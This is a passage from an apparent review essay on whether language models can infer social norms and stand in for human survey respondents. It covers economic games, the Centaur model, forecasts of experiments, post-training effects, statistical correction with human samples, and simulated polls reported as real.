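Economic games measure human conduct better because players usually win or lose real money. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with another, who has no say. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players earn the most in total if both cooperate, but each earns more by defecting. In a public goods game, players decide how much to put into a shared pot, which grows and is then divided equally.

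*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared existing human data with the results of 100 rounds played by models that had a memory of earlier rounds. In the version that shuffled the players, people cooperated 28.5 percent of the time, while several open models cooperated more than 80 percent of the time. We would expect this gap if models learned from text that cooperation is admirable, but post-training could also have produced it.

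Other models have erred in the opposite direction. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists earlier comparisons, including one from 2023 in which GPT-3.5 was fairer than people in the dictator game. In a 2024 comparison from the same list, GPT-3.5 behaved much as people do in cooperation and bargaining games, while GPT-4 was "hyper-rational". A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about how another will behave.

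*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) summarises a more favourable finding by Mei and colleagues (2024). They calculated how common each response was among people. Averaged across games, a randomly chosen response from a model was more common than one from a person.

That sounds better than it is. Suppose half of people split the money evenly, 30 percent give nothing and 20 percent give a quarter. The average commonness of a random person's choice is

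0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

A model that always splits the money evenly scores 0.5, which is higher than real people score, even though it leaves out half of what they do. The measure gives typical answers higher scores, and models' answers often vary too little anyway.

A model that matches people's behavior in one game may not match it in another either. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes a $20 dictator game in which people give between $6 and $9. A model told to pick random numbers from 6 to 9 would reproduce these gifts well, but the instruction contains no reason for giving, so the same prompt would be useless for predicting contributions to a public good. An auditor should develop a prompt on one game and test it on another.

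Many studies of games don't try to predict what people do. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), models played against each other, against simple strategies and against people. They did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and worse in games where the players have to coordinate. These results help predict how models will behave, but a high score doesn't show that a model plays like a person.

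Punishment would be especially informative, because people who pay to punish a selfish player show that they care about the norm. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes three games of this kind, including one in which a player can reject an unfair offer so that neither side gets anything. But it examines how models play, using versions of the games adapted for prompts. Rai and colleagues compared models' predictions of sanctions only with people's expectations, so we still need games with real costs to find out whether models overestimate actual punishment.

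### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a model built to predict human choices. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on a dataset of more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They used data from 90 percent of the participants for training and tested the model on the rest.

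The score was the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and models psychologists had designed for the individual tasks scored 0.56. These correspond to typical values of *p* of about 0.64, 0.56 and 0.57. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in experiments outside its training data, including some on moral decisions and economic games.

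In another test, Centaur predicted the choices of players in four economic games. It was right 64 percent of the time when the players were people, but 35 percent of the time when they were artificial agents with matched statistics. People who did the same task showed a similar pattern.

The critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts the next choice well. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, objected that it was given each person's earlier choices, and tested how it behaves without them. In one task, one of two options pays off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and after 50 rounds the rates swap. People notice and switch several rounds later. A rule that repeats the person's last choice would predict most of their choices, but if it played the task itself, repeating its own last choice, it would tend to stay with the same option.

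Centaur had a similar weakness. It predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it adapted to the swap less well, and in some runs not at all. The choices it predicted came from a standard learning model, not from people. In a second task, it did not explore more when it had more rounds left, although people do. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in that task using a different measure, so the evidence on exploration conflicts.

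Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks after removing the instructions or replacing them with an instruction to always output the letter J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When it was given only the sequence of earlier choices, it beat them on two. It did best with the original instructions, so it does use them, but patterns in people's earlier choices explain part of its success.

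Some critics object that Centaur doesn't explain the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". A model of behaviour alone would be enough for an audit of norms if its predictions were accurate. The missing history is a bigger problem because an auditor who wants to know whether candidates laugh at interviews has no record of each candidate's past interviews.

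Centaur's data also have little to do with norms, since they mainly concern learning and decision-making. The participants came largely from Western, rich and democratic countries. Binz and colleagues plan to add more data from social psychology and economic games.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments directly test predictions about what happens when one thing is changed. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate Americans in 70 survey experiments. The effects it predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects.

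The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), still reports high correlations, including for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended. But according to a commentary by Bickley, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, predicting them to be about twice their actual size. The correlations were also lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though similar to those of expert forecasters. GPT-4's predictions are therefore more useful for judging which message works better than for judging how large its effect is. A typical survey experiment also measures people's answers to questions rather than their conduct.

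In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) later repeated a survey experiment about judging accuracy and found the same weakness in effect sizes. Several effects had the right direction, but their sizes varied by model.

Models are also less accurate when one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of these interactions. This matters for norms because whether a behaviour is acceptable depends on the situation.

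*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested predictions of real-world behaviour rather than survey answers. The system predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78 percent accuracy. It had particular difficulty with experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, the topics most relevant here. The experiments were already published, so the training text may have contained their results.

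Vivalt's forecasts avoid most of that problem. For 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, was about 0.15, compared with 0.20 for always forecasting no effect and 0.19 for using the average effect in the other papers. Part of the error comes from noise in the studies.

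This is good evidence that current models can forecast how people respond to economic programmes. But an intervention can work by changing prices or information without changing what anyone considers acceptable, so this isn't direct evidence about norms.

### Vaccination in Ghana and Sweden

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, reached a less favourable conclusion about two trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination. The trials' outcomes came from administrative records rather than self-reports. In Sweden, offering 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points in the part of the sample the researchers used for testing. In rural Ghana, a small cash payment raised it by 13.3 points.

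The researchers gave GPT-4o and four open models a description of each participant and asked for the probability that the person would get vaccinated. Without data from the trials, the models' predicted vaccination rates were wrong by up to 75 percentage points. After the researchers trained the open models on related surveys and vaccination experiments, the four models' estimates of the Swedish payment's effect were 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points. GPT-4o's estimate was 4.2, but its training data may have included the published result.

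Training the open models on a pilot, a fifth of each trial, made their vaccination rates look realistic. Their estimates of the effects improved too, but not by enough to show that they had learned anything beyond the pilot. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in percentage points:

| Forecast of the effects | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
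| The pilot's own results | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect at all | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Error that chance alone could produce | up to 3.5 | up to 14.3 |

All the forecasts fall within the range expected by chance, so these trials can't show whether a model is good or useless. The trained models would have looked successful if they hadn't been compared with simple baselines.

The Swedish trial also shows how well people's own attitudes predict what they do. A logistic regression on participants' answers to four questions about vaccines had a skill of 0.17 compared with predicting the same rate for everyone in a treatment group. The answers improved predictions but left most of the uncertainty about individuals. Language models trained on the pilot did no better than this regression, with a skill of 0.15 to 0.17.

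In Ghana, the village mattered far more than the personal details in the prompts. The intraclass correlation, which measures how alike people in the same village are, was 0.65. Villagers may follow a shared expectation about vaccination, but they may also share a clinic or a supplier. A model with information about local norms might have done better, but this study can't show that.

Vivalt's results are better partly because the models were newer, and probably also because the models forecast the effect directly. Batistoni and colleagues instead simulated each participant and calculated the effect from the simulated answers, much as an auditor does with synthetic respondents. Predictions can also be accurate on average across many studies but far off in a particular one.

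### The missing test

None of these studies infers a norm from a model and then tests whether it predicts what people do. The rules that Bao and colleagues inferred from peer reviewers' scores also still need this test. There is even less behavioural evidence on differences between societies. The trials in Ghana and Sweden used different interventions, so they don't isolate a difference in norms.

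Economic games are a practical way to run the missing test of whether inferred norms match behavior, because researchers can measure the norm and the behavior in the same situation. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people rated how appropriate different offers were. The ratings peaked at the same offer whether a person or a language model made it. An auditor could ask a model to estimate such ratings for several countries, then compare the estimates with how new participants in each country play for money.

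The auditor should predict the offers separately from the model's estimated ratings, from ratings by people in the same country, and from the average offer in earlier games. If the human ratings predict the offers and the model's don't, the model's estimate of the norm is wrong. If neither predicts them, the norm may have little influence on behavior in that game, and the result wouldn't be evidence against the model's estimates.

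## Finding the sources of error and correcting for them

A language model might underestimate how differently two societies view laughing at a job interview because it learned too little about them or because the prompt didn't bring out what it had learned. Eriksson and colleagues write that their analyses can't distinguish between these explanations. This matters to an auditor because a better prompt can help only if the model already has the relevant knowledge.

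The table lists five possible causes of error:

| Possible cause | Test that would identify it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt doesn't draw out what the model knows | Find another way of asking the same model that gives more accurate answers | Direct for opinions within a country, weak for differences between societies |
| A narrow group guided the post-training | Post-train copies of one model on judgements from different groups | Direct evidence that post-training reduces variety, but whose values it favours is conjecture |
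| The model uses the rating scale badly | Fit a line from the model's ratings to people's on some scenarios, and test it on others | Direct for the overall level of ratings |
| The model saw little text from the society | Train matched models with and without more of that text | Correlations only |
| People rarely write about the norm | Count how often an open training corpus discusses each norm, and see whether the count predicts accuracy | Conjecture |

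### What a model knows but doesn't show

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found a clear case of a prompt hiding a model's knowledge of public opinion. They had GPT-4o answer 100 OpinionQA questions as 100 synthetic respondents and compared the answers with Pew's survey results using the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. The distance was 0.46. It fell to 0.22 when they instead asked the model once per question for the distribution of the public's answers.

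Part of the problem was that each synthetic respondent's answers hardly varied. The researchers tested 100 pairs of a respondent and a question 50 times each. In 57 percent of the pairs, the model gave the same answer every time.

The wording of a question can also obscure what a model knows. The Korean media survey has a question about "short-form OTT" services, and in Korea "OTT" suggests subscription services such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho replaced the term with YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok, the share of Gemini's synthetic respondents who reported watching short videos rose from 32 to 77 percent. The figure among the survey's human respondents was 70 percent, but only those who use video streaming were asked this question.

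The evidence is much weaker for differences between societies. When Eriksson and colleagues asked the models directly how appropriate a behaviour is in a named society, GPT-5.4's cross-cultural correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.31 on a subset of 30 scenarios. The other three models' correlations changed by less than 0.04. Prompts in local languages also helped only modestly. A better prompt may exist, so these results don't prove that the models don't know how the societies differ.

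### What post-training changes

Researchers can measure the effect of post-training by comparing a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the post-trained version of the same model. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, did this for three pairs of open models, using 59 Pew questions about the economy. The models either gave interview answers as synthetic respondents or estimated the distribution of answers directly. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, so lower is better:

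| Model | Synthetic respondents | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.703 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.415 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.573 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.643 | 0.347 |

Giving each of the four options an equal share would have scored 0.582, where lower is better. Post-training made the two larger models less accurate than this baseline as synthetic respondents, but it improved their direct estimates. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers could test only in its post-trained form, gave the best direct estimates, scoring 0.267.

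Post-training also changed how far apart the models placed groups such as Democrats and Republicans. As synthetic respondents, the base models reproduced about 70 percent of the real differences between groups, while the post-trained models exaggerated them to roughly twice their actual size. Post-training doesn't always make groups look more alike, so we can't assume it caused the compression between societies. The models compared were small to mid-sized. The same comparison isn't possible for the models most audits use, because the leading companies don't release their base models.

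Jang and colleagues tracked how models lose variety during training. They asked models to produce random answers at stated rates, such as one option 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent. For OLMo 2, whose developer has released the full training pipeline, the average distance from the stated rates was 0.24 before post-training. It rose to 0.32 after training on example conversations, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after the final stage. More training doesn't always have this effect. A Qwen model trained on much more code had a slightly smaller distance than its base model (0.17 compared with 0.20), while the version trained to follow instructions had a distance of 0.54.

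The tasks included a fair coin flip, so the raters' opinions probably don't explain the lost variety. Post-training may also move average answers towards the values of a narrow group of developers and raters, but none of these comparisons tests that. Haslett and colleagues found an American lean in Chinese models, which suggests that a developer's nationality isn't the main cause, though Chinese and American developers may use similar training data.

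### Misuse of the rating scale

All four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested rated everyday behaviour as less acceptable than people did and spread their ratings of different behaviours too widely. An auditor can correct both errors within one society by collecting human ratings for perhaps 30 scenarios, fitting a straight line that converts the model's ratings into human ones, and checking the line on other scenarios.

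Stretching or shifting all the estimates for a behaviour can't fix the estimated differences between societies, because it leaves their correlation with the survey unchanged. A simple misuse of the scale therefore can't explain why the models' cross-cultural correlations are so low.

Stretching the estimates to match the surveyed spread would even make them less accurate. Suppose the surveyed averages have a standard deviation of 1 across societies. The model's estimates have a standard deviation of *c*, correlate with the survey at *r*, and have the right average overall. The mean squared error is then

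1 + *c*² − 2*rc*.

With GPT-5's averages, *c* = 0.49 and *r* = 0.27, the error is 0.98. Stretching the estimates until *c* = 1 raises the error to 1.46, while giving every society the same estimate gives an error of exactly 1. The error is smallest, at 0.93, when *c* equals *r*. An auditor who wants the most accurate estimates should therefore shrink the model's differences between societies further, even though they are already too small.

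### Missing text

According to Libovický, a 2024 study by Kazemi and colleagues linked 44 percent of GPT-4o's ability to reflect a society's values to the digital resources available in the society's main language. Error rates were five times as high for languages with few resources. This fits the idea that models lack text from some societies, but those societies may also differ in how unusual and how varied their norms are. In the data on everyday norms, these two factors accounted for most of the link between development and accuracy.

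The idea that people don't write about ordinary norms is based on the models' greater accuracy for behaviour that people find vulgar. Across the 15 behaviours, accuracy correlated at 0.88 with how often respondents chose "vulgar" as the main problem. Eriksson and colleagues tentatively suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgarity, but they didn't measure how often people write about behaviours such as kissing or reading a newspaper.

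### Why asking more models helps little

Averaging models' estimates of American norms helps little because the models share mistakes, such as rating mumbling at the movies too low. They also tend to be less accurate on the same behaviours when they compare societies. Across the 15 behaviours in the study by Eriksson and colleagues, the four models' cross-cultural accuracy had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.90.

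The same thing happens on questions with a correct answer. In the 2026 benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote couldn't be used to identify which one.

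Choosing better models doesn't remove correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) explains that an auditor with a limited budget should pick the most accurate models if their errors are independent, but that when errors are correlated, a more varied group can do better even if its members are less accurate. The gains from variety are small, though, and adding human estimates helps more. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for variety gave at most 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than equally capable groups, and only 0.2 fewer on one benchmark.

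### Training on survey answers

One remedy is to train a model on survey answers from the societies it misjudges. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained separate versions of several small models on World Values Survey answers from ten cultural settings, such as Korea and Brazil. They then tested how well every version judged which texts people in each setting find offensive.

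If the training had taught each version its own culture, the Korean version should have been the best at judging Korean texts, the Brazilian version the best at judging Brazilian texts, and so on. The researchers divided each version's score on its own culture by the best score any version achieved there, then averaged the results. A value of 1 would mean every version did best on its own culture. A post-trained Llama model scored only 0.76, and the researchers conclude that survey data alone can homogenise cultures. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that survey training made synthetic respondents less diverse.

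Training also lowered the Llama model's score on a test of general knowledge from 45 to 43, and its average score on offensive texts from 30 to 28. The base version's score on offensive texts rose from 24 to 27, but its share of invalid replies fell from 20 to 15 percent, so part of the improvement may come from learning the answer format.

Adding descriptions of etiquette in specific situations raised the Llama model's distinctiveness from 0.76 to 0.89, and that of two other models by 0.02 each. When the researchers added Wikipedia articles as well, distinctiveness was no higher than with survey answers alone in any of the three models, so their claim that cultural narratives consistently improve it is too strong.

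### Giving the model people's values

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* describes a method that doesn't require retraining the model. The method turns a real respondent's answers to questions about core values, such as religion and authority, into a written description. The model then answers other survey questions as that person. Averaging the model's answers over many respondents from a country gives an estimate for that country.

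The researchers tested a range of open and commercial models on ten countries. For most combinations of model and country, these value personas gave more accurate averages than naming the country or describing people's demographics. The gains were largest for countries that models usually represent poorly, such as Ghana. However, the researchers compared the personas only with other ways of prompting a language model, so we don't know whether a simple statistical model would have done as well with the same answers.

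Even with value personas, the answers varied too little, so the researchers added a correction that increases the spread without changing the average. Suppose a model gives the answers 1 to 4 probabilities of 2, 10, 80 and 8 percent, for an average of 2.94. Raising the temperature to 2 spreads the answers out but also lowers the average to 2.81. The researchers then multiply each probability by exp(*β* × answer) and rescale the results to add up to one, choosing *β* so that the average returns to 2.94. The final probabilities are 6, 16, 56 and 22 percent, and the standard deviation rises from 0.51 to 0.78.

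The method needs survey data on values from the target country, so it can't help in countries without it. The researchers tested it only on the World Values Survey. A society's values are an unreliable guide to its everyday norms, so an auditor would have to test value personas separately on questions such as whether it's acceptable to laugh at an interview.

### Correcting with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference starts from human answers and uses a model to make their average more precise. Suppose 500 people in a country rate laughing at an interview, and the auditor knows their age, sex and education. The model predicts each person's rating from these characteristics. It also predicts ratings for 10,000 other people from the same population, whose characteristics appear in a census file but who never took the survey. The corrected estimate is

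human average + *λ* × (average prediction for the 10,000 − average prediction for the 500),

where *λ* is the weight that the auditor gives to the predictions.

In this invented case, the 500 people surveyed give an average rating of 3.9. The model's predictions average 3.1 for these people and 3.2 for the other 10,000. The predictions are 0.8 points too low for the people surveyed, but a constant error cancels out because it affects both averages in the brackets equally. The difference of 0.1 between the two averages suggests that the sample happens to include slightly too many people who tend to give low ratings. With a *λ* of 0.76, the estimate becomes 3.9 + 0.76 × 0.1, or about 3.98.

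The benefit depends on *r*, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings across people. With *n* human answers, *N* further predictions and the best choice of *λ*,

variance of the corrected estimate = variance of the human average × (1 − *r*²*N*/(*n* + *N*)).

If *r* is 0.6, the factor is 1 − 0.36 × 10,000/10,500, or 0.657, so the 500 answers are as informative as 500/0.657, or about 760, answers. If *r* is 0.2, the factor is 0.962, and they are only as informative as about 520.

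Here *r* measures how well a model predicts which people give higher ratings to a single behaviour. GPT-5's within-society correlation of 0.86 is not a substitute for *r*, because it measures how well GPT-5 ranks behaviours. A population estimate is the same number for everyone, so even an accurate one can't make the average rating of that behaviour more precise. The auditor needs a separate prediction for each person, and models do this less well.

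### How much the correction gains

In practice, *r* is usually low. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys, using more than three million census records for the further predictions. The best language model increased the effective number of respondents by an average of 2.8 percent for opinions and 2.6 percent for health. The increase for opinions corresponds to an *r* of about 0.17 and would make 500 answers as informative as about 514. Statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys increased the effective number by 7.5 percent for opinions and 12.2 percent for health.

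Language models are more useful for questions that no earlier survey has asked. GPT-5 mini predicted how people rate their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports that four ways of simulating respondents missed the true average on three survey questions by between 35 and 86 percent. Correcting the simulations with 100 human answers reduced the errors to about 3 to 5 percent. But a random sample of 100 people has no systematic error even without a model, so the gain in precision is a fairer measure of what the model adds. This gain averaged between 1 and 7 percent, depending on the method, and was 14 percent at best.

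When the researchers set the weight *λ* to 1 instead of estimating the best value, the result was less precise than the human answers alone, as if they had discarded at least a third of those answers. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports that the best weight was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one dataset and 40 of 133 in another, so the auditor should ignore the predictions for those questions.

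### What the correction assumes

Above all, the human sample must represent the population. If 70 percent of the sample are students, extra predictions may only make the estimate of a student-heavy average more precise. Wei and Zhu stress that the method doesn't by itself correct for people who refuse to take part or can't be reached. Survey weights can help, but only for characteristics the auditor has measured.

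The other assumptions are easier to check:

- The people in the larger file come from the same population, and both sources measure their characteristics in the same way.
- The auditor uses the same model version and prompt for everyone.
- The model hasn't trained on the human answers that the auditor uses for the correction. Otherwise its errors will look too small.
- The sample is large enough to estimate the correction. A national sample of 500 may contain only 20 people from a minority, which is too few for a separate correction.

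A correction may also go out of date. Kim and Cho learned a correction from the 2024 Korean survey and applied it to synthetic answers for 2025. It reduced the error but did no better than simple alternatives such as reusing the previous survey's results.

### When to correct, collect more data or drop the inference

Correction makes sense when the auditor has a representative sample and the predictions are cheap. Kim and Cho paid about $25 to have 8,000 synthetic respondents complete a whole questionnaire, so the 10,500 predictions in the invented case might cost about $33. That would buy the equivalent of 20 more respondents at about $1.65 each if *r* is 0.2, or about 260 at 13 cents each if *r* is 0.6. Even a weak model can therefore be worth using if the census file already exists and real respondents cost several dollars each.

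No fixed number of human answers is always enough. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) lists what the number needed depends on, including how much people's answers vary and which subgroup the claim concerns. An auditor should collect more human data when a pilot shows that the predictions barely follow people's answers, or when the claim concerns a small group. Krsteski and colleagues found that an auditor with few human answers should use most of them for correction rather than for training the model.

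Extra respondents should go to the questions where the model helps least. Ye and Yoganarasimhan show that, for equally important questions with equal costs, the number of respondents should be proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after correction. If that variance is four times as large for laughing at interviews as for drinking water, the question about laughing needs twice as many respondents. In their two datasets, correction alone reduced the mean squared error by 3.6 and 1.5 percent. Correction combined with moving respondents between questions reduced it by 11.4 and 10.5 percent.

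An auditor shouldn't infer a society's norms from a model when nobody can survey the society and no earlier survey has tested the model there on similar behaviour. Without human answers, the auditor can't measure the model's error, and a correction from another country may not work there. The auditor also shouldn't infer a norm if changing the format of the question moves the model's answer by more than the difference they want to report. In both cases, the auditor can still publish the answer as a finding about the model.

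## Using inferred norms in public debate

A job applicant whose family and friends have never worked in an office may not know whether to laugh at an interviewer's jokes. Job advertisements don't mention it, and interviewers may not realise that they care. If a language model could reveal the rule, the applicant could follow it, and the employer could decide whether it is a sensible way to choose staff.

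Bao and colleagues, who used models to look for hidden rules in peer review, argue that unwritten rules throughout society favour people who are already advantaged. Researchers at elite institutions, for example, learn to frame a paper as a compelling story without being told to. Once the rules are public, they say, outsiders can see what is holding them back and press institutions to change it. They would leave decisions to people, but suggest looking for such rules in hiring, where employers may silently reject candidates who seem a poor cultural fit, and in college admissions, where readers may penalise writing styles that are more common in some ethnic groups.

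### Would publication help people game the rules?

If a newspaper reports that interviewers treat laughter as a sign that a candidate will get on with colleagues, every candidate will laugh and interviewers will learn nothing from the laughter. Bao and colleagues reply that insiders already benefit from knowing the rules, so secrecy only protects their advantage. They add that people gaming a published rule is evidence that the institution needs to correct the rule.

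The point about insiders is convincing, because secrecy limits gaming to people with the right contacts rather than preventing it. The claim that gaming exposes a bad rule is weaker, because some measures work only while they are secret. A teacher who tests pupils on 20 words out of 500 learns a lot about their vocabulary, unless the pupils find out which 20. Publishing the list would ruin a test that had nothing wrong with it. The claim also makes the case for publication hard to refute, since even widespread gaming would count in its favour. Publication is easier to justify for a preference that serves no purpose, such as one for a particular accent, than for a signal that measures something useful.

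Both sides assume that the rule is real. If interviewers don't care about laughter, candidates who follow the published rule gain nothing and may seem odd. Insiders would be more likely to know that the rule is false, so the outsiders whom publication was supposed to help would suffer most. Nobody has shown that reviewers use the criteria generated by Bao and colleagues' model, so it would be premature to advise young researchers to spend less time on rigour and more on storytelling.

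### How much evidence does each use need?

An inferred norm needs the least evidence when it is offered as a **hypothesis** for people to examine. The hypothesis should be plausible and testable, and its author should say that nobody has tested it. For example, an employer who reads that interviewers may favour candidates who laugh can check this against recordings of past interviews. If the hypothesis is wrong, the employer has lost only the time spent checking.

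A **summary of measured opinion** needs evidence that it matches the data. If a city surveys 2,000 residents and has a model write the report, the opinions are real, but the model may invent a finding or leave out a caveat. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), doesn't generally require disclosure when AI only helps to write a report, because readers can judge the report directly. Readers can do that only if they can also see the survey results. The task force does require disclosure if the model sorted residents' written comments into categories.

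Using inferred norms in place of a poll requires evidence that the model accurately estimates answers to this kind of question, in this population, at this time. There is some evidence that models can do this for average norms in the United States, but the evidence suggests that they don't accurately estimate differences between societies. A model that did well on last year's questions may also miss a recent change in opinion, and detecting such changes is often the reason for running a poll. Rothschild and colleagues consider synthetic responses the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, especially when they replace people entirely, and recommend including at least some human respondents for comparison.

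### A poll without people

In March 2026, the American think tank Heartland Forward published simulated opinions as a poll. Its *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reports that 88 percent of Americans view maternal mortality as a serious problem and that 52.6 percent trust physicians. The company Aaru produced these figures by simulating thousands of people from demographic and behavioural data. This explanation appears only at the end of the document, in a passage that calls Aaru's data "exceptionally accurate" but does not name a model or compare any result with real people's answers. In a press release, Heartland Forward described the method as "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults".

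On 19 March, Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) reported that the findings showed most people trust their own doctors and nurses. As Weatherby and Recht point out in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, the story didn't originally mention the simulation. Axios later added a note that Aaru is "an AI simulation research firm". Twelve days after the first story, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) repeated the 88 percent figure, again without mentioning a simulation. People who repeat a number can easily drop a label that appears only at the end of a document or in a correction to one article.

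Some of the figures make little sense as simulated answers. Heartland Forward reported that nearly 60 percent of "respondents" said they or someone close to them had experienced complications during pregnancy or childbirth. The figure was 67.7 percent for rural respondents, and Heartland Forward concluded from this that the crisis affects rural communities more directly. Simulated people have no pregnancies or relatives, so these figures are at best a model's predictions of what real people would report, and they can't establish where complications are more common.

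The same project later commissioned a poll of 1,001 registered voters, described in Axios' *Poll* (2026), in which 77 percent said maternal health in America needs to improve. The questions differed, so the poll doesn't test the 88 percent figure. It does suggest that the simulation was right about widespread concern, though readers in March had no way of knowing that.

This wasn't an isolated case. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) describes another release from the same month, by the Public Sentiment Institute. FiftyPlusOne combines polls into averages, and it excludes any poll that contains simulated respondents, even alongside real ones. One of its reasons is statistical. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual margin of error is

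1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If 88 percent of respondents give an answer, the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points for 500 people and 0.3 points for 50,000. A company can generate 50,000 synthetic respondents almost as easily as 500, but they all share the model's mistakes. For the roughly 8,000 synthetic Koreans in Kim and Cho's study, the margin of error is at most 1.1 points, less than a tenth of the actual average error. FiftyPlusOne also warns of a feedback loop in which simulations draw on polls and polls draw on simulations until neither reflects actual opinion.

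### When a report changes the norm

A false report about a norm can become true, because norms depend partly on what people think others approve of. Suppose most people don't mind laughter at job interviews, but a newspaper reports that they do. Candidates who believe the report stop laughing, and interviewers hear laughter so rarely that they begin to find it strange. A survey a few years later might find that most people do mind it.

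Experiments support parts of this account. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott found that most of the young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Men who learned the actual level of support were more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied for jobs outside the home.

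Accurate reports can also weaken a desirable norm. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, told households in California how their energy use compared with the neighbourhood average. Heavy users cut back, but light users used more unless the message included a smiling face to show approval. Similarly, a report that most reviewers reward storytelling could encourage the rest to do the same. Anyone who publishes a hidden rule to criticise it should make the criticism as prominent as the rule.

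Both of these experiments used true information, but Salganik and Watts (2008) tested false information in *Leading the Herd Astray*. They ran an online music market with about 12,000 participants and showed some of them an inverted popularity ranking, with the least downloaded songs at the top. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually recovered. Musical taste isn't a social norm, but the result suggests that a false report can sustain itself for some time without convincing everyone.

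A model can also influence people without any published report. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a GPT-3-based writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants' texts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. The assistant was deliberately biased, and the survey measured people's own opinions rather than what they thought others approved of, so this is only indirect evidence about norms. But it gives some empirical support to the worry in *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI can blur the line between measuring opinion and manufacturing it.

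Three fake election polls in August 2026 show how quickly an unchecked figure can spread. An unknown group called Median Strategies made them up, and there is no evidence that a model produced the numbers. One poll gave Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, a lead of about 12 points, and she shared it as a sign of momentum. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the price of a bet on her winning rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes of Median's post.

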